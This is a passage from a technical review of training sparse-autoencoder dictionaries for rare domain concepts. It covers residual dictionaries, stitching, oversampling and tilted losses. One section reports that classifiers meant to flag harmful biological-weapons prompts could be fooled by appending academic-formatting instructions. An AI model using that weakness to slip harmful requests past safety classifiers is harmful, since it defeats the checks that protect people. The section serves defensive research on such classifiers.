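| General dictionary | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Medical dictionary that learned only missing linear concepts | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Medical dictionary with the reported pattern | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

If domain training had only added latents for missing linear concepts, total error and R² would fall and nonlinear error would stay the same, as in the wider Gemma Scope dictionaries described earlier. A higher nonlinear error means that the medical dictionary reproduces less of some other part of the activation, even if its total error is smaller. If the gain was 18 percentage points, explained variance in this example would be 0.88, leaving a total error of 0.12. That is less than the general dictionary's nonlinear error alone, so the reported pattern would be impossible.

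One possible explanation is that the medical dictionaries used fewer latents per token than the Gemma Scope dictionaries they were compared with, since the nonlinear error falls as L0 rises. Another is that they were undertrained after only 49 million tokens. An imprecise encoder makes errors that a linear map can't predict, so in that case a low R² could be a sign of poor training instead of a complete dictionary. O'Neill and colleagues don't discuss these possibilities, but they do propose training on two billion or more medical tokens from textbooks and research papers. That would give the widest dictionary about 1,900 tokens per latent and a far more varied corpus.

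### Carrying over to other medical text

A researcher who trains a dictionary on exam questions will usually want to use it on other medical text, such as patient records. O'Neill and colleagues did not test whether this works. The closest evidence comes from medical search, where Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, trained dictionaries on one medical collection and applied them unchanged to five others.

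Their dictionaries take embeddings as input, single vectors for whole passages or questions like those that Contriever produces, whereas all the dictionaries discussed so far work on a language model's activations for single tokens. Each of their latents therefore describes what a text is about, and a concept's frequency is the share of texts that deal with it. The dictionaries use TopK with 64 to 256 active latents.

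The training text was CURE, a collection of 244,600 passages from the biomedical literature. Besides reconstructing the embeddings, the dictionary learned to give a question and its relevant passages similar latents. For each question, the extra loss is

− log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / ( exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ) ) ],

where s⁺ is the cosine similarity between the question's latents and those of a relevant passage, s⁻ is the similarity to each of the other passages in the batch, and τ is a constant that controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar ones. Without sparse latents, a search engine would rank passages by comparing the embeddings directly.

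The table compares the two rankings for dictionaries with 256 active latents. The score, NDCG@10, runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a search engine places relevant passages nearer the top of its first ten results. BGE is an openly available embedding model, and Gemini is Google's embedding model.

| Collection | BGE embeddings | BGE dictionary | Gemini embeddings | Gemini dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
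| CURE (training collection) | 53.1 | 60.5 | 52.8 | 59.9 |
| MIRIAD (research articles) | 77.2 | 73.9 | 84.9 | 80.5 |
| NFCorpus (nutrition) | 38.2 | 35.6 | 42.2 | 37.4 |
| Bioinformatics | 27.0 | 28.1 | 51.4 | 44.8 |
| Biology | 12.7 | 10.1 | 32.9 | 26.4 |
| Medical sciences | 27.8 | 29.1 | 52.5 | 47.9 |

The last three collections pair questions from an online forum with web pages and encyclopedia articles, so they are furthest from CURE in style. The dictionaries scored about seven points higher than the embeddings on CURE, but the Gemini dictionary scored 4 to 7 points lower on every other collection. The BGE dictionary scored lower on three of the others and about the same on the remaining two.

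The gain on CURE came from the relevance labels rather than from sparsity. When Bouchacourt and Brison trained the BGE dictionary on reconstruction alone, it scored almost the same as the embeddings on CURE and within 2.5 points of them on the other collections. The Gemini dictionary trained this way lost 3.1 points on CURE and 3.8 to 6.1 on the others. So a dictionary trained only on reconstruction carries over to other medical text, losing modestly more there than on its own collection.

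Wider dictionaries transferred less well. With 128 active latents, increasing the BGE dictionary from 3,072 to 21,504 latents lowered its score by 1.7 points on CURE and by 7.4 points on MIRIAD. This is a reason to be cautious about very wide dictionaries trained on small domain corpora, such as the million-latent medical one, although the result comes from embeddings, which may behave differently from token activations.

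The latents' meanings carried over partly to other datasets. A language model described each latent from the CURE texts that activate it most, then used the description to predict whether the latent would fire strongly on other texts. Its predictions had a correlation with the latents' actual activations of 0.44 on unseen CURE texts, 0.33 on MIRIAD and 0.23 to 0.29 on the other four datasets. Five clinicians did much better, with a correlation of 0.81 and correct answers on 27 of 30 passages. But Bouchacourt and Brison chose the 30 latents for the clinicians' test from the 60 with the best automatic scores, so the result is weak evidence about a typical latent.

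In one of their examples, a latent labelled "pandemic impact" fires on a question about how kidney stones affect quality of life. The latent probably responds to the impact of health problems in general, and its label reflects the pandemic studies in CURE that activate it most. A researcher who relies on labels written from a single source could misinterpret such a latent when it fires on other text.

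All these dictionaries were trained on CURE, so the experiment does not show whether a general dictionary would have transferred better. The embedding models allow an indirect comparison. Even without a dictionary, MedEmbed, a version of BGE that its developer fine-tuned on clinical data, scored slightly below BGE on all six collections.

For source code, nobody appears to have published a comparison between a dictionary trained only on code and a general one.

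## Keeping general coverage: freezing the old dictionary and adding latents

Full fine-tuning raised explained variance on Koriagin and colleagues' three domains to between 0.83 and 0.85, but the dictionaries then performed much worse outside those domains, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Koriagin and colleagues measured this by retesting each fine-tuned dictionary on general web text.

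Explained variance on general text fell from 0.719 to 0.515 after training on United Nations debates, to 0.448 after chemistry and to 0.517 after Russian. Training on chemistry nearly doubled the unexplained share, from 0.28 to 0.55. L0 on general text rose from 50 to 81, 95 and 66 respectively. More active latents normally improve reconstruction, so the drop in explained variance would probably be larger at equal sparsity.

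A plausible explanation for the rise in L0 is that the sparsity limit applies only to the training text. Koriagin and colleagues trained with BatchTopK, then replaced it with fixed thresholds chosen on that same text, so nothing holds L0 at 50 on other text. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that inputs unlike a dictionary's training text need more active latents and often have larger reconstruction errors. Its dictionaries had not been fine-tuned, but the finding may apply here because ordinary web pages are unlike the billion tokens of chemistry used for fine-tuning.

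Forgetting can matter even to a researcher who studies only physics. They may want to know whether a latent for the Meissner effect also fires in casual conversation, or they may rely on explanations that others wrote for the general dictionary's latents. Both uses require the old latents to behave as they did before.

### Freezing part of the dictionary

One option is to freeze the encoder and retrain only the decoder. Every latent then fires on the same inputs as before, so its explanation stays valid. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) does this with dictionaries for image generators, using a small set of prompts from the new domain. The method can also replay stored activations from the original domain during training.

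Freezing the encoder also prevents any latent from starting to detect a missing concept. The decoder can only make adjustments like the one described earlier, where a magnetism latent adds a little of the Meissner direction every time it fires. Replaying general text limits the resulting harm to general reconstruction, but also limits the adjustment.

*SharedSAE* (2026) trains one set of latents jointly on several language models. To attach another model, it keeps the latents and their descriptions fixed and trains a new encoder, decoder and offsets for that model, which avoids having to explain a new dictionary each time. But this step adds no latents, so a concept with no latent in the shared dictionary would still have none.

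Recovering missing concepts without forgetting requires freezing the whole general dictionary and adding new latents. Koriagin and colleagues compared three ways to do this: training a residual dictionary, extending the general dictionary, and stitching in latents from a fine-tuned copy.

### The residual dictionary

Koriagin and colleagues call their version of the residual dictionary SAE Boost. It reads the original activation x and learns to predict the frozen dictionary's error, e = x − x̂:

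z′ = σ(W′x + b′)

ê = D′z′

Here σ is the rule that decides which latents fire. At inference, the researcher adds ê to x̂.

The formula for ê has no decoder offset, unlike that of an ordinary dictionary. An offset would add the same vector to every token, including tokens of general text on which no new latent fires. Without one, ê is exactly zero on those tokens and the old reconstruction is unchanged.

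For example, suppose activations have only two entries. Magnetism has the direction (1, 0), and the Meissner effect has the direction (0.6, 0.8), so the cosine between them is 0.6. The frozen dictionary has a single latent, which reads the first entry and writes it back. The example ignores the sparsity penalty.

| Passage | Activation x | Frozen reconstruction x̂ | Error e | Firing strength of the new latent | Sum x̂ + ê |
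|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetism only | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | (1, 0) |
| Magnetism and the Meissner effect | (1.6, 0.8) | (1.6, 0) | (0, 0.8) | 0.8 | (1.6, 0.8) |

The new latent learns to encode the second entry and decode it along the direction (0, 1). It is inactive on the first passage and fully corrects the reconstruction of the second.

The new latent only approximates the direction of the Meissner effect, (0.6, 0.8). The cosine between them is 0.8, because the magnetism latent already supplies the rest of the concept. A researcher who steers the model by strengthening the new latent would therefore add only part of the Meissner effect. The magnetism latent also fires at 1.6 on the second passage, although magnetism has strength 1 there. Freezing the old dictionary preserves such errors too.

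### Why the sum is one wider dictionary

The combined reconstruction is

x̂ + ê = Dz + c + D′z′ = [D D′] [z; z′] + c,

where [D D′] is a matrix with the columns of D followed by those of D′, and [z; z′] is the list of old firing strengths followed by the new ones. Both encoders read x, so they combine in the same way:

[z; z′] = σ( [W; W′] x + [b; b′] ).

This is the formula for a single dictionary that has the latents of both, so tools written for ordinary dictionaries work on it without changes. In the example, the combined dictionary has two latents, one for each entry of the activation.

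The second formula holds only if whether a latent fires doesn't depend on the other latents' activations. Under a TopK rule applied to all latents together, a new latent that fires strongly would push out an old one, and the old reconstruction would change. Fixed thresholds avoid this. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) train with TopK, then switch to a threshold chosen to let the intended number of latents through on average. Koriagin and colleagues also converted their dictionaries to thresholds.

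Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, prove the first formula for any number of dictionaries. In their own method, however, each later dictionary reads the remaining error instead of x:

z′ = σ(W′(x − x̂) + b′).

The latents and decoder directions can still be combined into one list, but no single ordinary encoder can compute the firing strengths. The dictionaries also have to run one after another, because each depends on the output of the previous ones. However, the general dictionary has already removed most common concepts from the later dictionary's input, which could make a rare concept easier to detect. Nobody appears to have compared the two kinds of input on domain text.

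### Extending and stitching

An extended dictionary adds new latents to the general one, freezes the old latents and trains the new ones to help reconstruct x. This sounds different from a residual dictionary, but the two reconstruction losses are identical:

‖x − (x̂ + D′z′)‖² = ‖(x − x̂) − D′z′‖².

Any difference in results must therefore come from other choices, such as the starting weights, the number of latents allowed to fire, or competition between old and new latents for the same slots. Koriagin and colleagues suspect that such competition harms the extended dictionary on general text, but they do not explain how they applied the sparsity limit to it, so readers cannot check this. They tried starting the new latents from random weights and from copies of the latents most active on the domain.

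Stitching avoids most of the forgetting by copying into the original dictionary only the latents that fine-tuning changed most.

A weakness of stitching is that a copied latent can duplicate an existing one. If the general dictionary already reconstructs a concept of strength 1 perfectly and a stitched latent adds it again, the error is 1, as large as if the dictionary had no latent for the concept.

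*Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, which introduced the technique, added latents from a 1,536-latent dictionary to a 768-latent one, one at a time. Of the 657 latents whose cosine similarity with every existing latent was at most 0.7, 628 reduced the reconstruction error. Of the 879 latents above that threshold, 598 increased it. Fine-tuned latents start as copies of the old ones, so many are likely to stay close to them. The latents that changed most are the safest to add, although they also began as copies of latents for something else.

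### Results on three domains

Koriagin and colleagues gave each method 1,024 new latents and trained it on a billion tokens per domain. The target L0 is 50 for the general dictionary and 5 for the residual dictionary. The table shows explained variance, with L0 in brackets. For the United Nations debates, the extended dictionary in the table started from random weights. The version that started from copies did slightly worse, with an explained variance of 0.770 on the debates and 0.714 on general text.

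| Method | UN debates | General text | Chemistry | General text | Russian | General text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General dictionary alone | 0.693 (56) | 0.719 (50) | 0.571 (47) | 0.719 (50) | 0.455 (57) | 0.719 (50) |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.850 (50) | 0.515 (81) | 0.837 (50) | 0.448 (95) | 0.829 (50) | 0.517 (66) |
| Stitching | 0.703 (57) | 0.719 (50) | 0.590 (49) | 0.715 (50) | 0.505 (60) | 0.702 (50) |
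| Extended dictionary | 0.774 (64) | 0.716 (52) | 0.726 (56) | 0.714 (52) | 0.741 (71) | 0.708 (52) |
| Residual dictionary | 0.774 (61) | 0.719 (50) | 0.716 (52) | 0.719 (50) | 0.725 (62) | 0.719 (50) |

(Each general-text column belongs to the domain on its left.)

The residual dictionary does not change results on general text. L0 stays at 50, which means that the new latents hardly ever fire on such text. On the domains, the dictionary closes between a quarter and a half of the gap to perfect reconstruction. Full fine-tuning still does much better there, by 0.08 to 0.12, because freezing prevents thousands of old latents from adapting to the new text.

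Koriagin and colleagues conclude that the residual dictionary strikes the best balance, but the extended dictionary is closer to it than that suggests. The extended dictionary's explained variance is the same on the debates, 0.010 higher on chemistry and 0.016 higher on Russian, although it uses 4 more latents per token on chemistry and 9 more on Russian. On the debates, training the residual dictionary with a target of 10 active latents instead of 5 raised explained variance by 0.007, or 0.0014 per extra latent. At that rate, the extra latents would account for a little over half of the extended dictionary's lead on chemistry and most of it on Russian. The rate could well be different for those domains, and the researchers did not publish a comparison at equal L0.

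The extended dictionary's scores on general text also drop only slightly, and some of the drops may be noise. When Koriagin and colleagues later tested combinations of three domains, they reported general-text scores for each combination three times, and the three scores for extended dictionaries ranged from 0.701 to 0.708. Drops of 0.003 and 0.005 are smaller than that spread, but the drop of 0.011 after training on Russian is larger. The two methods minimize the same reconstruction loss, so they should give nearly equal results. The residual version is easier to control because the new latents have their own sparsity target.

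To check that the gains do not depend on their own general dictionary, the researchers repeated the residual experiment with a public one that He and colleagues trained for Llama-3.1-8B. Its training data was SlimPajama, a broad mix of web pages, books, code and scientific papers. The public dictionary has about 32,000 latents, so the residual dictionary adds only 3% more.

| Text | Model | Explained variance, general dictionary | With residual dictionary | Patched loss, general dictionary | With residual dictionary |
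|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN debates | Qwen | 0.693 | 0.774 | 2.464 | 2.279 |
| UN debates | Llama | 0.668 | 0.756 | 2.350 | 2.240 |
| Chemistry | Qwen | 0.571 | 0.716 | 0.935 | 0.767 |
| Chemistry | Llama | 0.551 | 0.702 | 1.208 | 0.995 |
| Russian | Qwen | 0.455 | 0.725 | 4.716 | 2.060 |
| Russian | Llama | 0.657 | 0.713 | 2.538 | 2.411 |

The gains on chemistry and the debates are almost the same for both models. The gain on Russian is much smaller for Llama, whose general dictionary already handled Russian well. On general text, the Llama dictionary's explained variance stayed between 0.671 and 0.676, compared with 0.672 before, and its patched loss changed by at most about half a percent.

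The Russian result for Qwen shows how poorly a general dictionary can perform. Its patched loss of 4.716 means the model gave the correct next token a typical probability of 0.9%. With the residual dictionary, that rises to about 13%.

### What the gains could consist of

Residual dictionaries for six other languages raised explained variance to between 0.695 and 0.748. Japanese improved most, from 0.348 to 0.695, with only five more latents per token.

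Much of the error may lie in a few directions that nearly all Japanese tokens share, such as one that marks the language. This is a simpler explanation than five latents per token supplying thousands of missing Japanese concepts, which would be surprising. If the general dictionary leaves out a vector that is the same on every token, the error increases on every token, and one new latent that is always active can fix it. Similar shared directions could exist for the style of diplomatic speeches or the format of the chemistry text. The chemistry text comes from CAMEL, a project on conversations between language-model agents, so much of it is probably machine-written and uniform.

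With 1,024 new latents and five active per token, the average new latent fires on about one token in 200. If a missing concept occurred on one token in 10,000 and made up a tenth of the variation there, recovering it would raise explained variance by only 0.00001. The increase from 0.571 to 0.716 therefore comes from common directions, and it doesn't show whether the new latents recovered the rare concepts they were added to capture.

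Two controls would help interpret the gains. The first is a residual dictionary trained on more general text and tested on the domain. Any improvement it produced would be due to the additional latents, not to the domain text. Results from Gadgil and colleagues suggest that this improvement could be considerable. They trained eight dictionaries one after another on the same 800 million tokens of broad text, each on the error left by the earlier ones. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the eight together explained 0.995 of the variance, while a single dictionary with the same total number of latents and comparable sparsity explained 0.948. Training in stages on the same text also did better on the two smaller models they tested.

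Gadgil and colleagues found that later dictionaries tended to learn narrower latents. On a small Pythia model, a latent in the first dictionary responded to programming terms in general, while one in the last responded to particular terms such as "syntax error" and "Java". This is encouraging for finding rare concepts, but a few published examples can't show how common such latents are.

The second control is a residual dictionary with a random, frozen decoder, which would show how much of the improvement on chemistry requires meaningful directions. Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries with either the encoder or the decoder frozen at random values. These explained between 0.27 and 0.43 of the variance, and the best scored only 12–13% below fully trained dictionaries. On tests that use latents to detect or edit concepts, the gap was 1–5%.

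Koriagin and colleagues ran neither control, but other evidence suggests that their new latents learned something about the domains. *Resurrecting the Salmon* found that a large part of a general dictionary's error on medical text is linear, so a residual dictionary has structure to learn. Koriagin and colleagues' new chemistry latents also scored higher than a random sample of the general dictionary's latents in automated tests of explanations of what each latent represents.

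### Undertrained latents can do as much harm as forgetting

Freezing protects the old latents but not the combined reconstruction. On any token, adding the residual dictionary's output changes the squared error to

‖e − ê‖² = ‖e‖² − 2 e·ê + ‖ê‖².

The error therefore falls only if e·ê is greater than half of ‖ê‖². Training pushes the residual dictionary to satisfy this condition on domain text. Because the training data includes no general text, nothing penalizes a new latent that fires on a web page and adds a vector unrelated to the error there.

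Koriagin and colleagues tracked this effect while training the residual dictionary for the United Nations debates. With fewer than 100 million tokens of training, the dictionary could lower explained variance on general text by up to 31%. This presumably means a fall from 0.719 to about 0.50, since they report their other changes relative to the starting value. Full fine-tuning on the same debates left explained variance slightly higher, at 0.515. After 200 million tokens, the residual dictionary lowered explained variance on general text by less than 1%.

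The caption of the figure that plots these results instead lists the critical amount as 50 million tokens. The discrepancy matters to someone with a limited corpus, and 200 million is the safer number to plan with, though it comes from only one domain, one model and one dictionary size.

The cause is not obvious. By 50 million tokens, the average new latent has fired about 240,000 times, so it has not lacked examples. The latents may need more training steps to become selective. If so, a different learning rate could speed this up. Koriagin and colleagues warn against stopping early based on domain scores, which can be good even while the latents still interfere with general text.

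Most of the domain corpora described earlier are smaller than this. In the running example, the researcher retrieved 13.9 million tokens of physics text and would need about 14 passes through them to reach 200 million. Each pass contains the same roughly 930 occurrences of the Meissner effect. Repetition would give the latents more training steps, but it would also make them more likely to fit particular sentences.

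The researcher should regularly measure explained variance on general text during training and continue training until it returns to the frozen dictionary's level. If the corpus runs out first, they can raise the new latents' firing thresholds until explained variance recovers, though the new latents will then help less on the domain. They can also include some general text when training the residual dictionary, with the frozen dictionary's error on that text as the target. Latents that would increase this error then learn not to fire on such text.

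Koriagin and colleagues mixed in general text only when testing ordinary fine-tuning. They varied the proportions and the number of training steps, and plotted explained variance on the debates against explained variance on general text. The residual dictionary came closer than any of the mixtures to high explained variance on both, and it needed no general text. They do not report the plotted values.

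### How many latents to add, and how many may fire

The researchers also varied the number of new latents that may fire on each token of the debates.

| Target for the new latents | Explained variance, UN debates | L0, UN debates | Explained variance, general text | L0, general text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (general dictionary alone) | 0.693 | 56 | 0.719 | 50 |
| 5 | 0.774 | 61 | 0.719 | 50 |
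| 10 | 0.781 | 66 | 0.719 | 52 |
| 20 | 0.788 | 76 | 0.719 | 56 |
| 50 | 0.798 | 106 | 0.721 | 72 |

The first five active latents raise explained variance by 0.081, and the next 45 add only 0.024. With a target of 50, about 22 new latents fire on each token of general text but improve its reconstruction by only 0.002. Latents that fire that often outside their domain are unlikely to represent concepts specific to diplomacy. Koriagin and colleagues chose a target of 5, which fits this evidence.

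They did not vary the number of new latents, and for rare concepts this number probably matters more. By the rule of thumb from Anthropic's dictionaries, a dictionary with 1,024 live latents has an even chance of covering a concept that occurs about once per thousand tokens. The Meissner effect occurs about once per 15,000 tokens in the retrieved physics text, so a residual dictionary of that size would probably miss it.

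The rule may be too pessimistic for residual dictionaries, because the frozen dictionary already covers many of the common concepts that would otherwise take up latents. But the results on languages suggest that it leaves some common directions uncovered, and the new latents would learn these first. A researcher interested in the Meissner effect should therefore try about 16,384 new latents. With a target of 5 active latents per token, the average new latent would fire on one token in about 3,300. A wider residual dictionary may also need more training before it stops interfering with general text. Nobody appears to have measured how the safe amount of training grows with width.

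### Several domains at once

Since a residual dictionary leaves the general one unchanged, a researcher can train one for each subject and add all their outputs to the same frozen reconstruction:

x ≈ x̂ + ê₁ + ê₂ + ê₃.

Each residual dictionary was trained separately to correct the frozen dictionary's error, so their corrections can overlap. A Russian text about chemistry could activate both the Russian and the chemistry latents. If two dictionaries add the same missing component v, the sum contains it twice and the error is ‖v − 2v‖² = ‖v‖², the same as if neither had been added. If all three add it, the error is four times as large as with none.

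Koriagin and colleagues combined the residual dictionaries for United Nations debates, chemistry and Russian, then tested each domain again. They did the same with extended and stitched latents. The table shows explained variance with the latents for one domain and with those for all three.

| Text | Residual, one domain | Residual, all three | Extended, one domain | Extended, all three | Stitched, one domain | Stitched, all three |
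|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN debates | 0.774 | 0.770 | 0.774 | 0.760 | 0.703 | 0.670 |
| Chemistry | 0.716 | 0.711 | 0.726 | 0.712 | 0.590 | 0.510 |
| Russian | 0.725 | 0.714 | 0.741 | 0.720 | 0.505 | 0.503 |
| General text | 0.719 | 0.712–0.715 | 0.708–0.716 | 0.701–0.708 | 0.702–0.719 | 0.674–0.685 |

The residual dictionaries lost the least when combined, between 0.004 and 0.011 on the domains, while the extended dictionaries lost 0.014 to 0.021. The extended dictionaries remained slightly ahead on chemistry and Russian, but their L0 on Russian rose to 81, compared with 66 for the residual dictionaries. Stitching in three sets of latents made reconstruction of the debates and chemistry worse than with the general dictionary alone, as one would expect if duplicate latents accumulate.

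The same problem arose in the original stitching experiments, which combined latents from many dictionaries. The experiments added only latents whose cosine with all existing ones was below 0.7, but the remaining overlap still degraded the reconstruction. Retraining the decoder on 100 million tokens fixed this. A researcher with many residual dictionaries could try the same repair, though changing the old decoder directions would lose some of the benefit of freezing.

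This is an easy test because diplomatic speeches, chemistry and Russian have little in common. Physics and chemistry share vocabulary and notation, so their residual dictionaries would probably correct many of the same errors. Results on general text worsen only slightly with three domains, by about 0.004 to 0.007, but if the effect grew in proportion to the number of domains, twenty would worsen them by 0.03 to 0.05.

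Training the dictionaries in sequence avoids double corrections. The chemistry dictionary would then learn from the error that remains after both the general and physics dictionaries are applied, as in the staged training of Gadgil and colleagues. But the chemistry dictionary would depend on the physics one, so the researcher could no longer use, replace or remove them separately. Someone who studies one subject at a time can more simply load only that subject's residual dictionary alongside the frozen general one.

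## Oversampling and reweighting rare material

Adding latents to a frozen dictionary suits a researcher who already has a good general one. A researcher who has yet to train one, or is willing to retrain it, can instead give rare material more weight during training. Oversampling does this by mixing extra domain text into the general text, and the tilted loss does it by giving badly reconstructed tokens more influence.

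### The arithmetic of oversampling

If a share α of the training tokens comes from domain text and the rest from general text, a concept's frequency in the mixture is

p = αp_D + (1 − α)p_G,

where p_D is its frequency in the domain text and p_G its frequency in the general text. In the earlier example, the Meissner effect occurs on one token in ten thousand of physics text and one in ten million of general text. With α = 0.1,

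p = 0.1 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ = **1.009 × 10⁻⁵**,

which is about a hundred times its frequency in general text. The table gives the result for other shares, along with what happens to a concept that never occurs in physics text.

| Share of physics text | Frequency of the Meissner effect | Increase | Frequency of a concept found only in general text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10 million | – | 100% of its original value |
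| 1% | 1 in 910,000 | 11 times | 99% |
| 10% | 1 in 99,000 | 101 times | 90% |
| 50% | 1 in 20,000 | 500 times | 50% |
| 90% | 1 in 11,000 | 900 times | 10% |

Raising the share of physics text to 10% makes mentions of the Meissner effect a hundred times as frequent. Going from 10% to 90% increases them only another ninefold and cuts the frequency of purely general concepts to a ninth.

By the rule of thumb from Anthropic's dictionaries, a dictionary needs about N live latents to include a concept that occurs once every N tokens. The general dictionary in the running example has 65,000 live latents, so a share of 10% would leave the Meissner effect just below the cutoff. The researcher would need about 15%, or 23% with the retrieved text, in which the effect occurs only once every 15,000 tokens. A dictionary with 12 million live latents, like Anthropic's largest, could include the concept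 with a share of only 0.1%.

General concepts lose less than the last column suggests. A 10% share of physics text lowers the frequency of every purely general concept by the same factor, so their order does not change. They lose latents only when physics concepts overtake them. If 3,000 physics concepts enter a dictionary with 65,000 live latents, they displace about 3,000 general concepts, just under 5%, and these are the rarest ones the dictionary would otherwise have covered. Grammar and everyday vocabulary are about equally common in both kinds of text, so they are not at risk.

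In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that every activation is a sum of a few directions from a fixed set. They prove that a dictionary with suitable sparsity approximately recovers the directions most prevalent in its training text. A larger dictionary recovers those directions and some less prevalent ones. They tested the theory on embedding models, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents.

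Two dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their latents. Principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the main directions in data, mostly gave no shared directions and never more than 15%. About 70% of the concepts found with 4,096 latents also had a match in all five larger dictionaries. If this holds for token activations, a researcher can compensate for oversampling by adding latents, which would go first to the general concepts that the domain text had pushed out.

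The proof also requires that for any two concepts, each sometimes occurs without the other. Text from a single domain can violate this condition, for example if superconductivity is mentioned only in academic prose. Web pages and forum posts in the mixture supply the missing cases.

Oversampling does not create new examples of a concept. The researcher in the running example has 13.9 million tokens of physics text, enough to fill a 10% share of a 139-million-token run. In a billion-token run at the same share, the physics text would repeat about seven times. Retraining the whole dictionary also takes far more compute than training a residual dictionary, and it does not preserve the old latents.

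### Anthropic's experiment with biology text

The September 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* describes a trial of oversampling on Claude 3 Sonnet. Trenton Bricken, Jonathan Marcus and two colleagues wanted latents specific to biological weapons for use in safety work, but even their dictionary of 34 million latents had few. They generated synthetic text on the subject and added it to the dictionary's training mix.

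The researchers compared dictionaries trained with and without the added text by checking which latents were most useful for recognizing harmful prompts about biology. Without the added text, the most relevant latents responded to materials for making dangerous or illegal things in general, including bombs and recreational drugs. With it, the most important latent responded to passages about modifying pathogens, and another important one responded to the dispersal of viral particles. The researchers took this as evidence that oversampling can direct a dictionary towards safety-relevant concepts without the compute needed to capture everything in the model.

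The account is a few paragraphs long, and Anthropic asks readers to treat it like preliminary results from a colleague at a lab meeting. It does not report the share of biology text, the number of latents gained, or any measurements of the dictionary on other subjects. It therefore supports the claim that topic latents become more detailed, but does not show what the general concepts lost. It also does not include a second dictionary trained without the biology text, which would show how much the leading latents vary between runs.

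Bricken, Marcus and colleagues used oversampling again in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, a study of classifiers trained on latents to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons. They oversampled synthetic biology text for both models they studied, a smaller one with 18 layers and Claude 3 Sonnet, for which they used a million-latent dictionary. They trained the classifiers on synthetic prompts, then tested them on several other synthetic sets and on one called "human".

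Oversampling improved the classifiers on every test set except the human one. If people wrote the prompts in that set, as its name suggests, it is the closest of the tests to real use. The dictionary's extra text, the classifiers' training prompts and most of the tests were synthetic, so part of the gain may come from patterns common to machine-written text.

Bricken and colleagues trained one dictionary on what they call a "90% bio mix". A classifier that read the dictionary's latents had a ROC AUC of 0.96 on prompts that the researchers had translated into other languages or encoded as strings of characters, compared with 0.90 for a classifier that read the full activation. A ROC AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The result favors latents over activations on unfamiliar formats, but it does not isolate the effect of oversampling, because the comparison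 did not include a dictionary trained on an ordinary mix.

In three of the study's synthetic sets, a latent for instructions about academic formatting was active on 10–15% of the prompts, mostly harmless ones. The classifiers had learned to treat such instructions as a sign of harmlessness, and adding them to harmful prompts made almost all of these look harmless. Stock phrases like these would take up latents in the dictionary too. The researchers also found that the training text for the language model, the dictionary and the classifier must either all include markers for the user's and assistant's turns or all omit them. Domain text should therefore have the same format as the text the dictionary will be used on.

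Bricken and colleagues also trained a classifier on only the dictionary's reconstruction error, and it did about as well as those trained on latents or full activations. They suspect the L1 penalty is the cause, because it shrinks firing strengths and so leaves a small part of each latent's direction in the error. A concept that a probe can read from the error may therefore already have a latent. Measuring how much of the concept's signal the reconstruction retains, as described earlier, can show whether it does.

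### The tilted loss

Oversampling gives more weight to a topic. Muhamed and colleagues proposed giving more weight to tokens that the dictionary reconstructs badly, whatever their topic. Their objective comes from tilted empirical risk minimization (TERM), a general training method that Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, analyze in detail. For a batch of N tokens with losses L₁ to L_N, the tilted loss is

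L̃(t) = (1/t) log [ (1/N) Σᵢ exp(tLᵢ) ].

The tilt t sets how much large losses count. As t approaches 0, the formula becomes the ordinary average, and as t grows without limit, it becomes the largest loss in the batch. A negative t gives the largest losses less weight.

The gradient shows how this changes training. Differentiating the logarithm puts the sum of exponentials in the denominator, and the factor t from each exponential cancels the 1/t in front:

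∇L̃ = (1/t) · Σᵢ t exp(tLᵢ) ∇Lᵢ / Σⱼ exp(tLⱼ) = Σᵢ wᵢ ∇Lᵢ,

**wᵢ = exp(tLᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(tLⱼ).**

Each token's gradient is the same as in ordinary training but is weighted by wᵢ instead of 1/N. The table shows a batch of four tokens with losses 1, 1, 1 and 5.

| Tilt t | Weight of each token with loss 1 | Weight of the token with loss 5 | Tilted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
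| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 2.16 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 3.67 |
| 10 | almost 0 | almost 1 | 4.86 |

When the tilt t is small, the tilted loss is approximately the average loss plus t/2 times the variance of the losses. In this batch the variance is 3, so a tilt of 0.1 gives 2 + 0.05 × 3 = 2.15, close to the exact value. A small positive tilt therefore penalizes a dictionary for reconstructing some tokens much worse than others.

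The ratio of two tokens' weights is exp(t(Lᵢ − Lⱼ)), where t is the tilt, so the effect of a tilt depends on how much the losses differ. If a model's activations are ten times as large, the squared reconstruction errors grow a hundredfold, and a tilt of 1 has about the same effect as a tilt of 100 did before. A tilt that works for one model or layer may be far too strong or too weak for another.

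Oversampling also amounts to reweighting. Suppose physics text makes up one token in a thousand of the general text. Raising its share to 10% has the same effect on the average loss as leaving the text unchanged and multiplying the loss of each physics token by

(0.1 × 0.999) / (0.9 × 0.001) = 111.

The researcher chooses this weight by topic before training, whereas the tilted loss sets the weights anew in every batch according to the errors.

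### The TinyStories experiment

Muhamed and colleagues first tried the tilted loss on an eight-layer language model with one million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They trained two 64-latent dictionaries from scratch on its seventh layer, one with the ordinary loss and one with a tilt of 10⁹, and compared versions with an L0 of 16.

The tilted loss lowered the largest reconstruction error and slightly raised the average error. Rare tokens had smaller and less variable errors than under ordinary training, which is the most direct evidence that the tilted loss shifts training towards rare material.

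The decoder directions were also more spread out than the ordinary dictionary's. They had lower cosine similarities with one another, and explaining their variance took 40 principal components rather than 21. Muhamed and colleagues interpret this as wider coverage of concepts, but random directions would also be spread out, so spread alone is weak evidence of what the latents represent.

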